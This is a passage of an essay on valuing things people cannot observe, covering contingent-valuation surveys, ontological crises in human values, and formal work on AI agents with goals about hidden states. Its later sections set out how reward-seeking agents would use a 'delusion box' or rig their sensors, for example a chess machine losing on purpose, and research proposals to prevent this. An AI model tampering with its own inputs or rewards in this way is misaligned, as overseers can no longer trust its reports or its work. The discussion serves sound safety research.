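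In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had similarly found that people in Ontario said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the province's lakes than to clean up the lakes in one region. In a Vancouver survey published in 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch asked some people only what they would pay for rescue equipment and staff for disasters, and the median answer was $25. Others first said what they would pay for better environmental services of every kind, and then how much of that should go to rescue equipment and staff. Their median for the equipment and staff was $1.

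Critics call this *embedding*. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, define it as giving similar answers where economic theory suggests, and sometimes requires, different ones. They recommend an adding-up test. Suppose one group would pay $20 to save a forest, and a second group, told that this forest is already safe, would pay $15 to save another. A third group should then pay about $35 for both. (The sum is approximate because someone paying for both has $20 less to spend on the second.) If the third group would pay only $22, the answers are inconsistent and don't establish what the second forest is worth. As far as Diamond and Hausman knew, no survey had passed such a test.

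One explanation of embedding is that people are paying for a *warm glow*, the pleasure of having done something good. Someone who wants that pleasure can get it by saving 2,000 birds, so she has little reason to pay more to save the other 198,000. If this is right, her $80 measures the value she places on feeling generous, and an economist would be wrong to treat it as the value of the birds.

Arrow and colleagues took these results seriously because there was no behaviour to check the answers against. If someone's answers about strawberries are inconsistent, her purchases can show what she prefers. Without purchases to observe, they wrote, some internal consistency is "the least we would need".

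### Replies to the critics

Neither side was disinterested. Alaska had paid for Carson's survey, and Exxon sponsored much of the critics' research.

In the bird study, one group heard that 2,000 birds were much less than 1 per cent of the population, and another heard that 200,000 were about 2 per cent. This was a weakness, because both may have sounded like hardly any, but a person who thinks 2,000 birds are hardly any should not pay $80 to save them.

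It can be reasonable for people to give the same answer when the numbers change. The panel pointed out that someone may care that a species survives without caring how many members it has, so a disaster that leaves the species safe is no loss to her. Similarly, a donor who wanted human life to continue somewhere beyond the horizon might pay as much for a small colony as for a large one. This could explain why people gave similar answers about different numbers of birds, but then the answers should all have been close to zero, because none of the birds belonged to an endangered species.

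Carson's main reply was that most surveys don't show this pattern. In a *scope test*, researchers describe a larger good to one group and a smaller good to another, and check whether the first group would pay more. Carson (1997) reviewed the published tests in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* and argued that people's answers usually depend on scale if the survey describes the alternatives clearly. He thought the failures came mostly from careless surveys. This explanation risks being circular if researchers decide that a survey was careless only after it has failed.

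Bishop (2018) found little evidence that good feelings cause embedding, and suggested that embedding may also occur outside surveys. He also thinks a study should count the warm glow, because if a woman enjoys having helped to protect the birds, that enjoyment is part of what she gets for her money. A court might agree with him, but someone who wants to know whether she cares about the birds themselves has to separate that concern from her enjoyment of helping.

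Another reply is that some survey questions give people a reason to answer honestly. When a government can compel everyone to pay $30 for a plan that it adopts, a person does best to vote for the plan if she thinks it is worth that much to her, and against it otherwise. Carson and colleagues relied on this in designing their question. Questions about voluntary gifts don't give the same incentive. Someone who hopes that other people will pay to save a river may say that she would give too, to encourage the charity to launch an appeal, and then give nothing. This may partly explain the gap in Montana between what people said they would give and what they gave.

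The argument assumes that people think the survey might influence what the government does. A respondent who thinks nobody will read her answer has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to think hard about it. Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau tested this in *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012), using a field experiment in which some participants had to pay according to their choices and others faced no direct cost. They concluded that people can reveal their preferences truthfully without paying if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This is encouraging, but people who expect a government to listen to them may differ in other ways from those who don't.

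The respondents in the Exxon Valdez survey would have been right to take it seriously, because the Coast Guard later introduced a plan much like the one they had voted on. A tanker leaving Valdez then had trouble steering, and its escort pushed it away when it was about 100 feet from the rocks.

### Hopeless or merely difficult

In 1994 Hausman was doubtful about contingent valuation but more optimistic than Diamond, who thought it was hopeless. After almost two decades of further research, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, came to agree with Diamond. He thought people still exaggerated what they would pay and embedding was still unsolved. There was still a large gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept for losing it.

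The public already owned a clean Prince William Sound, so the loss from the oil spill is the sum that would have compensated people for it. In *Environmental Valuation*, Knetsch argues that this sum is usually far larger than what people would pay to prevent the loss. He also doubts that people's survey answers measure economic value of any kind. Carson and colleagues agree that compensation would be the right measure. They asked what people would pay instead because people find it implausible that anyone would offer to buy their consent to an oil spill, and because the resulting figure would, if anything, be too low.

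Hausman wanted governments to give the surveys no weight until researchers had solved these problems. He suggested that experts could work out the cost of restoring damaged places and Congress could decide the rest. Carson and colleagues object that restoration doesn't make up for the years when the animals are missing. A company could create extra habitat as compensation, but deciding how much is enough requires knowing how much the public cared about what it lost. Congress also has to find out what citizens want, and a survey may be a better guide than letters from the people who feel most strongly.

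Lusk (2012), in *How Reliable Are Surveys of Public Opinion and Preference*, notes that the 2012 symposium in which Hausman's article appeared also contained two papers that generally favoured the method. Whitehead (2013) and his co-authors replied that Hausman had been selective in the studies he reviewed, but they did not claim that the argument was over.

### The Deepwater Horizon valuation

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop and a large team published a valuation of the damage in *Science* in 2017. They told some respondents about damage to marshes, birds and recreation, and told the rest about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals as well. Households would pay at least $136 on average to prevent the smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger. The team multiplied the second figure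 by about 112.6 million households to get a total of $17.2 billion.

The answers rose with the scale of the damage, but only by an eighth. Whether that is enough depends on how much people should care about dolphins and corals after being told about the birds, which economic theory doesn't specify. The NOAA panel's members had already met this difficulty in 1994, when they complained that officials were treating any statistically detectable difference as an adequate response to scale. They said "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate".

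The officials responsible for the Gulf based their claim on the cost of restoration, not on the $17.2 billion estimate. BP, which leased the rig, agreed in its 2016 settlement to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

Governments have not followed Hausman's advice to ignore such surveys. The damage rules under the federal Superfund programme for hazardous waste explicitly recognise contingent valuation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to replace its 2023 guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations with the 2003 version. Under the 2003 guidance, officials should prefer evidence from actual choices, other things being equal, because people have to live with the results of their choices. The guidance also accepts that surveys can estimate non-use values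 and calls for scope tests.

### What an economist can check

The people in these surveys differ somewhat from the donor who pays for a colony she will never hear from. About a third of the respondents in the Exxon Valdez survey thought they would probably visit Alaska, so they may have been paying partly for their own future holidays. Nearly all of them would also have heard about another big spill on the news, so even the donor's brother, who ranks only his own experiences, might vote for escort ships to avoid seeing pictures of dying otters.

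Arrow and colleagues describe existence value as the satisfaction that people derive from a place's "mere existence". People might want the place to survive, or they might enjoy believing that it has. The difference hardly matters for a claim against an oil company. A survey could separate the two by asking some respondents to vote on a cheaper plan that would let oil spill into Prince William Sound but keep the spill out of the news. Respondents who value only the belief should like that plan as much as one that uses escort ships to prevent the spill, while those who care about the Sound itself should not.

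Even so, the surveys' methods can be used to examine a preference without showing the person its object. Economists could ask one group of possible donors what they would pay for a colony of a thousand settlers and another group what they would pay for ten thousand, then repeat the questions two years later. They could also tell some donors that the engines are less reliable than expected and see whether they would pay less, as people did when they doubted that the escort ships would work. If the amounts didn't depend on the number of settlers or the reliability of the engines, and changed at random from one year to the next, it would be hard to believe that the donors had any settled preference about the colony.

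People could pass all these tests and still exaggerate. Suppose a man says he would pay $40 for the small colony and $80 for the large one, but would really pay half as much in each case. His amounts rise with the colony's size, and he may give the same ones every year. To detect the exaggeration, somebody has to ask him for the money, which is possible before the launch but not when the question is how much he values settlers already out of reach. An economist could halve his figures if people generally pay half of what they say, but she would be assuming that they exaggerate as much about distant settlers as about rivers in Montana. Arrow and colleagues doubted that any automatic correction would work even for oil spills.

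## What becomes of a preference whose object does not exist

An economist who asks people about distant settlers can assume that such settlers could exist. People have also cared, often more deeply, about the ghosts of their ancestors, the approval of a god, or a soul that makes someone the same person from birth to death. A better account of the world may include none of these.

### A missing cake and an empty question

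A boy walks home from school looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, but she was too busy to make it. He is disappointed, but nothing is wrong with his preference. Everyone in the house knows what sort of cake he wanted, and he could still bake one himself.

Suppose instead that two spaceships drift apart, and someone asks which of them is really moving. A commenter under *Three Responses to Incorrect Folk Ontologies* explains that in special relativity each ship moves relative to the other, and no further fact settles the question. If a man wants the donor's colony to be truly at rest, physicists can't say that his wish has failed, as the boy's mother can say of her son's, because their theory has no state of true rest. They can only ask what he wants the colony to be at rest relative to.

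An *ontology* is a list of the kinds of thing someone thinks the world contains. An *ontological crisis* happens when a goal refers to something that is missing from a new and better list. Learning what a thing is made of is usually less serious than learning that it doesn't exist. One commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a 2012 post by Wei Dai, says he had no trouble eating apples after learning about atoms. Another thinks it is far harder to cope with something that isn't real than with something that merely isn't fundamental.

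Ghosts are probably like the cake. If a ghost is a mind that outlives its body, we understand roughly what it would be for one to exist. A soul that makes someone the same person over time is more like true rest. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. If a soul made him who he was, there would be a fact about where he went. Parfit did not believe in such souls, and thought that anyone who knew what happened to each half would know everything there was to know. The man had wanted to survive the operation, and it isn't clear whether he got what he wanted.

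### What the wish was for

A wish may be unclear even when its object is only absent. A woman who says "I want the ghosts to be happy" may want no ghost to be unhappy. She then gets her wish if there are no ghosts, just as a teacher who wants none of her pupils to fail gets hers if she has no pupils. Or the woman may want there to be happy ghosts, in which case she doesn't get her wish if there are no ghosts.

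Suppose a woman gives a value of 10 to a world in which her ancestors' ghosts are happy and −10 to one in which they are unhappy. We can't infer from these figures what a world without ghosts is worth to her. It could be 10, 0 or −10, and her preferences would still be coherent. While she was certain that there were ghosts, none of her choices depended on that value, so she may never have considered it.

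### The pointers problem

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that people have to infer because they can't observe it directly. According to *The Pointers Problem*, trees, rocks and other people's happiness are all latent variables, and so is most of what people value. But these variables belong to one person's model of the world, and another model may contain nothing that matches them. Wentworth's problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

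In his main example, an AI system tries to learn what a man wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world a genocide is happening in a remote country, but no snapshot shows it, so the man ranks that world equal to a similar one without a genocide. Snapshots of a few other worlds show mass graves, mostly in pictures of news broadcasts, and he ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that he objects to genocide only when it is reported in the news.

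Asking him about the system's possible actions instead would help a little. But he would have to predict what each action would lead to, and he may lack the concepts to understand some actions at all. Wentworth doubts that people before modern times had the concepts needed to judge genetic engineering.

In the genocide example, the victims are real, and the man would be horrified to learn of them. But if he cares about ghosts, which don't exist, a helper with a better picture of the world has no hidden facts about them to report. Wentworth concludes that the helper is stuck. If it uses the man's picture of the world, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses its own, his values may refer to nothing.

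Wentworth is more hopeful that "tree" refers to something real. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still learn about one tree by examining another, so "tree" picks out a pattern with predictive power. The donor's idea of a person also has a lot of predictive power, but the idea of a ghost probably doesn't.

### Depression, and whom to trust about it

Some latent variables predict well without matching any single thing. In his clarifications of *The Pointers Problem*, Demski gives the example of depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, though we talk as if it were one hidden cause. Demski imagines people who want to be rid of depression but can't grasp this more detailed account. In his example, their AI helper understands all the links between the symptoms but has no concept of depression as a separate thing.

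The helper shouldn't just convince people that they are cured, and it would do its job poorly if it adopted their cruder picture of depression. Wentworth suggests treating its picture and theirs as two languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski thinks there may be no good translation, in which case he would rather the helper recognised this than acted on the least bad one. He also doubts that people have much reason to want a translation. They want a helper whose judgement they can trust, as they might trust a psychiatrist whose research had led to better treatments. They can believe that such an expert judges their depression more accurately than they do.

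So Demski proposes that the helper use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. The helper's estimates of how depressed people are should match the truth rather than people's own opinions, since it could get people to agree with it by fooling them.

This answer works well for depression, because patients and psychiatrists largely agree on what getting better looks like. It works less well for ghosts, because a believer may well choose a medium rather than a physicist as her expert on whether her grandmother's ghost is happy.

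### Three reactions to losing the ghosts

Demski admits that caring about nonexistent ghosts seems harmless at first. If there are no ghosts, none of them are sad, and a person may already know how she would change her mind if she stopped believing in them. He therefore imagines someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. They are her reason to be honest, work hard and not murder her relatives. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she wouldn't know what to do, and she wouldn't trust her first reaction. He describes three things she might do.

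She might remove the ghosts from her values and keep the rest. She used to value honesty as a way of pleasing her ancestors, and she would now value it without that reason.

She might drop every value she had justified by the ghosts. She would still enjoy beauty, physical pleasure and dancing outside ceremonies, but she would no longer care much about truth or family. This response follows the logic of her old morality most strictly, but few people would want a relative like her.

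Or she might keep the values she would have come to hold anyway and give up those that the belief in ghosts had distorted. This seems the most sensible option, but she would have to work out what she would have valued if she had grown up in a family that had never believed in ghosts.

A critic on LessWrong thinks the example is contrived, because most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts. A mother protects her children because she loves them, whatever she says about her ancestors. Another critic points out that people who burn incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in with their neighbours, or because they like the smell. If most believers are like this, the first reaction describes them well, since their motives never depended on ghosts as much as they claimed.

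Demski could grant that and still say that some people would need help deciding how to react. In a comment under *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that nobody should impose a general solution on them. People have often had to give up believing in things they valued, and they have views about which ways of doing so are good. He wants a helper to learn those views.

### Whether a believer who loses God changes her values

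LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear example of such a crisis. The believer's goals suddenly seem obsolete or even nonsensical, and she has to reconstruct her preferences. Dai disagrees in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He thinks a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is much like the same world without the gods, so losing faith is a small change compared with learning to describe everything as particles.

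One LessWrong commenter goes further and claims that a believer who loses her faith changes her beliefs but not her values. The commenter compares her to the boy who expected a cake. On this view, she would still love God if God existed, and she has discovered that the world is worse than she thought.

Others reply that God's role differs from cake's. Biscuits are still good when there is no cake, but a believer may hold that kindness is good only because God commands it, so that without God she has no reason to value it. The commenter answers that kindness was then never one of her basic values. The commenter accepts that if she valued only God, the world is now worthless to her, and sees no contradiction in this.

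That answer is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test. If she stops praying and devotes herself to the poor, the commenter can say that she cared about them all along. The commenter even suggests that values might be defined as whatever survives such changes, and on that definition no believer's story could count against the claim. She might say instead that she lost her old values and formed new ones.

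A commenter under Dai's post describes a believer who would be affected by losing her belief in God even if her values stayed the same. Suppose that avoiding God's displeasure matters more to her than any amount of anything else. Her taste for music then only breaks ties between actions that God minds equally. If she became certain that God did not exist, such tastes would be all she had to guide her choices. Someone replied that she would never reach that point, because she couldn't be quite certain that there was no God, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of displeasing him would outweigh any amount of music. The same person added that real believers are probably not like this, since they often break what they take to be God's commands.

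### Translating a utility function

Dai also imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its utility function is about coins and furniture, and the robot works well until a prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics. The program then crashes because the new model contains nothing labelled "coin".

An agent with experience-only preferences would avoid this problem, because the signals that reach its sensors are the same in either model. Likewise, the donor's brother can change his mind about physics and still know what he wants. But this doesn't help people who want something beyond their own experience. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt to help them.

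In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's procedure has five steps:

1. Write down, for each model, where every move leads from every cell and what the agent would see there.
2. Choose a translation that gives, for each new cell, the probability that it counts as each of the old cells. Choose a second translation from old cells to new ones.
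3. Score the pair. Translate a new cell into the old model, make a move there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what the agent would see. Bad matches add to the score.
4. Start from random translations and keep making small changes that lower the score, until no small change lowers it any further.
5. Give each new cell the average of the old cells' values, weighted by the translation.

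The best translation that de Blanc found was:

| New cell | Counts as |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | old cell 1 (left end) |
| 2 | old cell 2 |
| 3 | old cell 2 (0.503) or old cell 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | old cell 3 |
| 5 (right end) | old cell 4 (right end) |

The right end of the corridor had a value of 1 and the other cells 0, so new cell 5 has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. Most people would agree with that. De Blanc mentions that one could argue for new cell 4 instead, since the corridor is longer than expected, but he thinks this is barely plausible.

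If the agent had instead wanted to be in old cell 3, new cell 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle cell would have a value of 0.496, even though no cell in the old model had a value near 0.5.

The translation can't be perfect, because five cells can't be matched one-to-one with four. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle cell is certain to reach cell 4. Translating there and back with de Blanc's figures gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36. The penalty for a certain result is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the translation gives that result, so this move adds about 1.02 to the score.

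Several choices in the method are arbitrary. The score gives equal weight to errors about what the agent will see and errors about where it will be, and other weights might favour another translation. The search also stopped at different translations depending on where it started, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large models.

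### The procedure applied to ghosts

Suppose an old model has two states. In one the ghosts are happy, with a value of 1, and in the other they are unhappy, with a value of 0. Burning incense always makes them happy, and neglecting them always makes them unhappy, but everything looks the same in both states. The new model has a single state, without ghosts. If that state counts as "ghosts happy" with probability *q*, the score is proportional to

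−ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* is 1/2. The world without ghosts therefore gets a value of 1/2, whether or not anyone burns incense.

If we add a dance that also makes the ghosts happy, two actions lead to happy ghosts and one to unhappy ghosts. The score is then proportional to −2 ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 2/3. The world without ghosts is now assigned a higher value only because the believer used to think a dance would please them. This doesn't affect her choices here, because the value is the same whatever she does, but it is hardly the value she would have given that world herself.

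The procedure gives quite a different result if she believed the ghosts had visible effects. Suppose she used to think honesty pleased the ghosts and happy ghosts made her neighbours friendly. She now thinks honesty wins her neighbours' trust, and that trust makes them friendly. The two models have the same structure, so the best translation turns happy ghosts into trusting neighbours. De Blanc intended this, because he wanted a translation to depend on the models' structure, not their labels. She will keep being honest, as in the first of Demski's reactions. But she may object that she wanted her grandmother to be happy, and that her neighbours' trust is no substitute.

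Dai suspects that no translation scheme will be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary morals. A commenter under *Ontological Crisis in Humans* thinks the problem is that too many schemes would work. Even if we require that the robot still collect coins in the house it was built for, countless translations meet that requirement but differ in other situations.

### What a fully informed person would want

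Many philosophers would ask what the believer would want if she knew more, rather than compare her models. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton's theory of the informed adviser is similar, as is a proposal Demski lists, which defines people's values as what they would think if they knew somewhat more, were somewhat smarter and had grown up longer together.

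Such a test explains why buying incense for the believer does her no favour. If she knew there were no ghosts, she would rather have the money. She might still want any ghosts that existed to be happy, so knowing the truth would remove her reason for buying incense but not necessarily her preference.

It is less clear which information she should have. Brandt limited it to what is available in a person's own time. An eighteenth-century woman's wish to save her dog's soul might then pass the test, and the same wish in her descendant might fail. Without that limit, she would need to know the final truth about the world, perhaps in terms nobody has yet thought of.

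David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people's responses to a fact depend on how it is described. "Your grandmother can't hear you" may move the believer to tears, but a complete list of particles that conveys the same fact probably won't. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some lives depend on not knowing certain things, so a fully informed person can't experience them as the people living them do. For example, a woman who knows that there is no God may be badly placed to judge a life of faith.

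*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. If we say no, he may ignore their suffering, which was perhaps his real concern. If we say yes, we help him by telling him something we don't believe. Or we can explain modern theories of moral status, if he is willing to listen. A commenter doubts that we are much better off than he is. We would tell him to think about suffering and explain it as a felt quality of experience, but we couldn't say what that is. Another commenter answers that science has greatly improved our ontology since his time. The first replies that science has improved our predictions, but that different ontologies can make the same predictions.

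### When two translations are equally good

Suppose "has a soul" could mean either "can feel" or "understands right and wrong", and the altruist has no view about which he meant. One commenter suggests choosing the action whose worst score, under any translation, is highest. Another suggests adding up the logarithms of the scores, which ranks actions in the same order as multiplying the scores. With some invented scores, these rules disagree:

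| | If a soul is the ability to feel | If a soul is moral understanding | Worst score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up meat | 9 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Eat only well-treated animals | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The first rule also requires the two columns to use the same scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. Multiplying avoids this problem, because doubling every score in one column doesn't change the order. But the result depends on what counts as zero. The altruist would have to choose a rule, and he couldn't work out which one by learning more about animals.

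### What would settle a case

Sometimes there is nothing to settle. If the altruist dislikes meat anyway, he can give it up without deciding what a soul is.

In other cases, the best evidence would come from questions that separate the possible wishes, preferably asked while the person still holds the old belief. We could ask the believer whether she would rather have no ghosts than unhappy ones, and whether she would still keep her promises if her ancestors didn't mind. From her answers we would learn how she values a world without ghosts, and which of her other values depend on them. Later we could give her the facts in different words and in a different order. If she always ended up wanting the same things, it would be reasonable to act on those wishes. If her wishes changed with the wording or the order, there might be no fact about what she had wanted, and she would have to decide what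 to want now.

Parfit's patient could answer such a question before the operation if we asked whether he would pay the surgeons to destroy one half of his brain, so that only one person woke up. If he would, he wants to be the only person who carries on his life, and he would be disappointed if two people woke up. If he wouldn't, it may be enough for him that someone wakes up with his memories and character, and he can want that without believing in a soul.

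## Machines with goals about hidden states

The donor and her brother could both be machines. An engineer who gives a machine a goal has to decide whether the goal is about the machine's sensor inputs or about the states of the world it infers from them. A cleaning robot could aim for a camera image with no dirt or for a floor with no dirt. Both goals lead the robot to sweep, but if it discovers that it can cover the camera, only the first goal gives it a reason to do so.

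Theorists usually study this choice with a simple model. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its *history* is the list of its actions and observations so far. The agent predicts what would follow each possible action and picks the one with the highest expected utility, counting later steps as well as the next one.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what such an agent would do if it could control its own inputs. They gave it a *delusion box*, which stands for any mechanism that alters observations before they reach the agent. With every action, the agent also sends the box a small program that determines what the agent will see.

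They compared four agents with different utility functions:

- A *reinforcement-learning* agent values reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation.
- A *goal-seeking* agent values receiving certain observations, the sooner the better.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent values predicting its next observation correctly.
- A *knowledge-seeking* agent values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

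Ring and Orseau argue that all of them except the knowledge-seeking agent will use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there. The goal-seeking agent shows itself the observations it was meant to work for, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that it can easily predict. The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from observations that it wrote itself, so it has no lasting use for the box.

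For the reinforcement-learning agent, they work out how much evidence it needs. Let P be the probability it gives to having a working box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box brings a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

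P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box works. If honest work brings 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident, and they argue for most of their results without fully proving them.

An agent that uses the box is working as built, because it was made to value its inputs and the box is the easiest way to improve them. A forged letter would likewise satisfy someone who ranks only her own experiences.

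The result applies to agents that calculate with a utility function, and many trained systems may not do this. Engineers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, but Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that a system trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal. Turner argued in *against rewards over observations* that no reward based on observations could specify what we want from a clever, far-sighted agent that can't see the whole world at once. He later withdrew the argument because he came to think that rewards shape a system during training and don't specify what it should pursue.

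### Hibbard's hidden variable

While writing *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, so he relied on his mental model of the house rather than on what he could see and hear. The paper (Hibbard 2012) proposes building machines that do the same. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the model. If the utility depends on something hidden, the agent averages it over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities given its history.

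His main example is an environment with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step they change together:

- *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise. One time in a hundred, it does the opposite.
- *r* becomes what *s* was.
- *v* becomes what *r* was.

The agent has two readings, which show *s* and *v*, but never sees *r*. It also has a delusion box, which lets it set both readings to any value. At every step it announces "true" or "false", and its goal is for the announcement to match "the environment variable that is not observed".

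At the start, the agent has no model for this phrase to refer to, so until a certain step, M, it follows a training goal that only makes it explore and learn. It then switches to the goal its designer intended.

During training, the readings usually repeat every seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | true | false | true | true | true | false | false |
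| *v* | false | false | true | false | true | true | true |

Steps 1 and 4 have the same readings but are followed by different ones, so something unseen must affect what comes next. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if uninterrupted, so the readings can't be what records the position in the cycle. Hibbard argues that the shortest model that fits these observations has three variables and the rules above. He checked part of the argument with a program that tried 1,458 sets of rules, and only these rules reproduced the cycle. The learned model contains exactly one unseen variable, so the phrase in the agent's goal now refers to *r*.

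After the switch, the agent leaves the box off. Since *r* is always what *s* was one step earlier, an agent with accurate readings gets *r* right every time. With the box on, it would have to work *r* out from old readings, and the occasional reversals of *s* would make its answer less reliable. After a hundred steps it would be right only about 66 per cent of the time. Flattering readings wouldn't make up for this, because its goal is about *r*.

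The agent avoids delusion because it needs information. Hibbard admits that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model could stop observing and lose nothing. His method also fails if the designer's description matches nothing in the learned model, or matches several things. The model may also be wrong. In a shorter note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He supports his proposal with two examples and doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

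A verificationist need not object to a preference about *r*, because *r* affects what the agent sees next, even though the agent never sees *r* itself. In much the same way, a floor affects the light that reaches your eyes.

### Learning the goal from rewards

A designer who uses Hibbard's method has to describe the goal in advance, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. Rewards are more convenient because someone can give them when she is satisfied. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent meant to keep this convenience without having a reason to tamper with its sensors. The agent is supposed to maximise an unknown utility function, and it treats reward as evidence about that function.

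Inferring the utility function from rewards does not, by itself, change the agent's incentive to get the highest reward it can, honestly or not. If the agent receives a reward of 1 in some state, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give that state a value of 1. It then expects the state to be worth exactly as much as the reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess machine that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It has two hypotheses about its goal:

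| | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the machine loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to always read 1. This reading rules out the hypothesis that losing is bad, so the machine becomes certain that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and a neutral position at 0, so it chooses the plan.

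Their solution is to limit which actions the agent may take. The agent can predict its reward in two ways, from what it knows about its sensors and from what it believes about its goal. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that the action might lead to. The chess machine may not lose with a fixed sensor, because it would be certain of reading 1 while its beliefs about its goal give that reward a probability of only 1/3. It may lose with an honest sensor, but this is worth

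2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so it prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the agent values an action just as its present beliefs about its goal imply, so it gains nothing by tampering with the evidence. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. They compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does.

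They also tried the idea in a toy world of twenty states, some of which had faulty sensors. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state whose sensor reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors.

Everitt and Hutter proved their result only for an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. The designer must also give the agent initial beliefs about its goal that agree with its predictions about honest sensors, and they leave open how to do this reliably. The agent will still tamper with its sensors if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that a state is good whenever the sensor reports a high reward. This hypothesis is like the brother's preference, and no reward can count against it. Everitt and Hutter's later report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement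 Learners* (2018), lists delusion boxes among several ways a learning agent can go wrong and suggests remedies for each.

### Rewards that no sensor reports

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. She usually doesn't see the result. Kosoy asks when an agent in Alice's position could learn to do well. Kosoy measures this by *regret*, the gap between the utility the agent can expect and the utility it could expect if it had known the true environment from the start.

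Sometimes an agent cannot learn which of its actions does good. Suppose it has two buttons and a screen that stays blank. Either the left button does one unit of good and the right button none, or the other way round. If the agent considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects half a unit of good per press whichever button it chooses. An agent that knew which button worked would get a whole unit per press, so the expected gap between the two agents grows with every press. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not the monster exists.

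To exclude such cases, Kosoy counts two states as different only if some course of action would make different observations likely in each, and she lets the reward depend only on these differences. She proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that is sure to end and whose average result is the reward of the state in which it began.

The agent doesn't need to run the experiment all the time, and sometimes it shouldn't. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips by working levers outside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at the metal inside, but opening the shutter makes the machinery jerk and ruins whatever the machine has made. The machine should look occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

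Kosoy can then bound the agent's regret if the experiment's expected length has a fixed upper limit and there are no *traps*, actions whose damage the agent can never undo. The agent may need the experiment even if it can see everything. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can tell them apart by sight, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it has weighed some.

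The launch meets neither condition, because nobody at home can run an experiment on the distant colony or call the ship back. Kosoy discusses a similar case, a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stopping the bullets with its own body. Nothing the robot will observe depends on what happens to the person afterwards. Kosoy can still allow a reward for saving the person if she gives up any guarantee of learning and asks only that the robot do what is best by its own initial beliefs. She finds this unsatisfying because it gives no guarantee about any particular environment and is far too hard to compute. She would rather have the robot consult an adviser who knows about the traps, and thinks a guarantee of learning might then be possible, though she hasn't proved it.

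The donor can act sensibly on her estimate of 0.7, but no theorem guarantees that she will do nearly as well as someone who knew how the colony would fare.

### Goals written as expected observations

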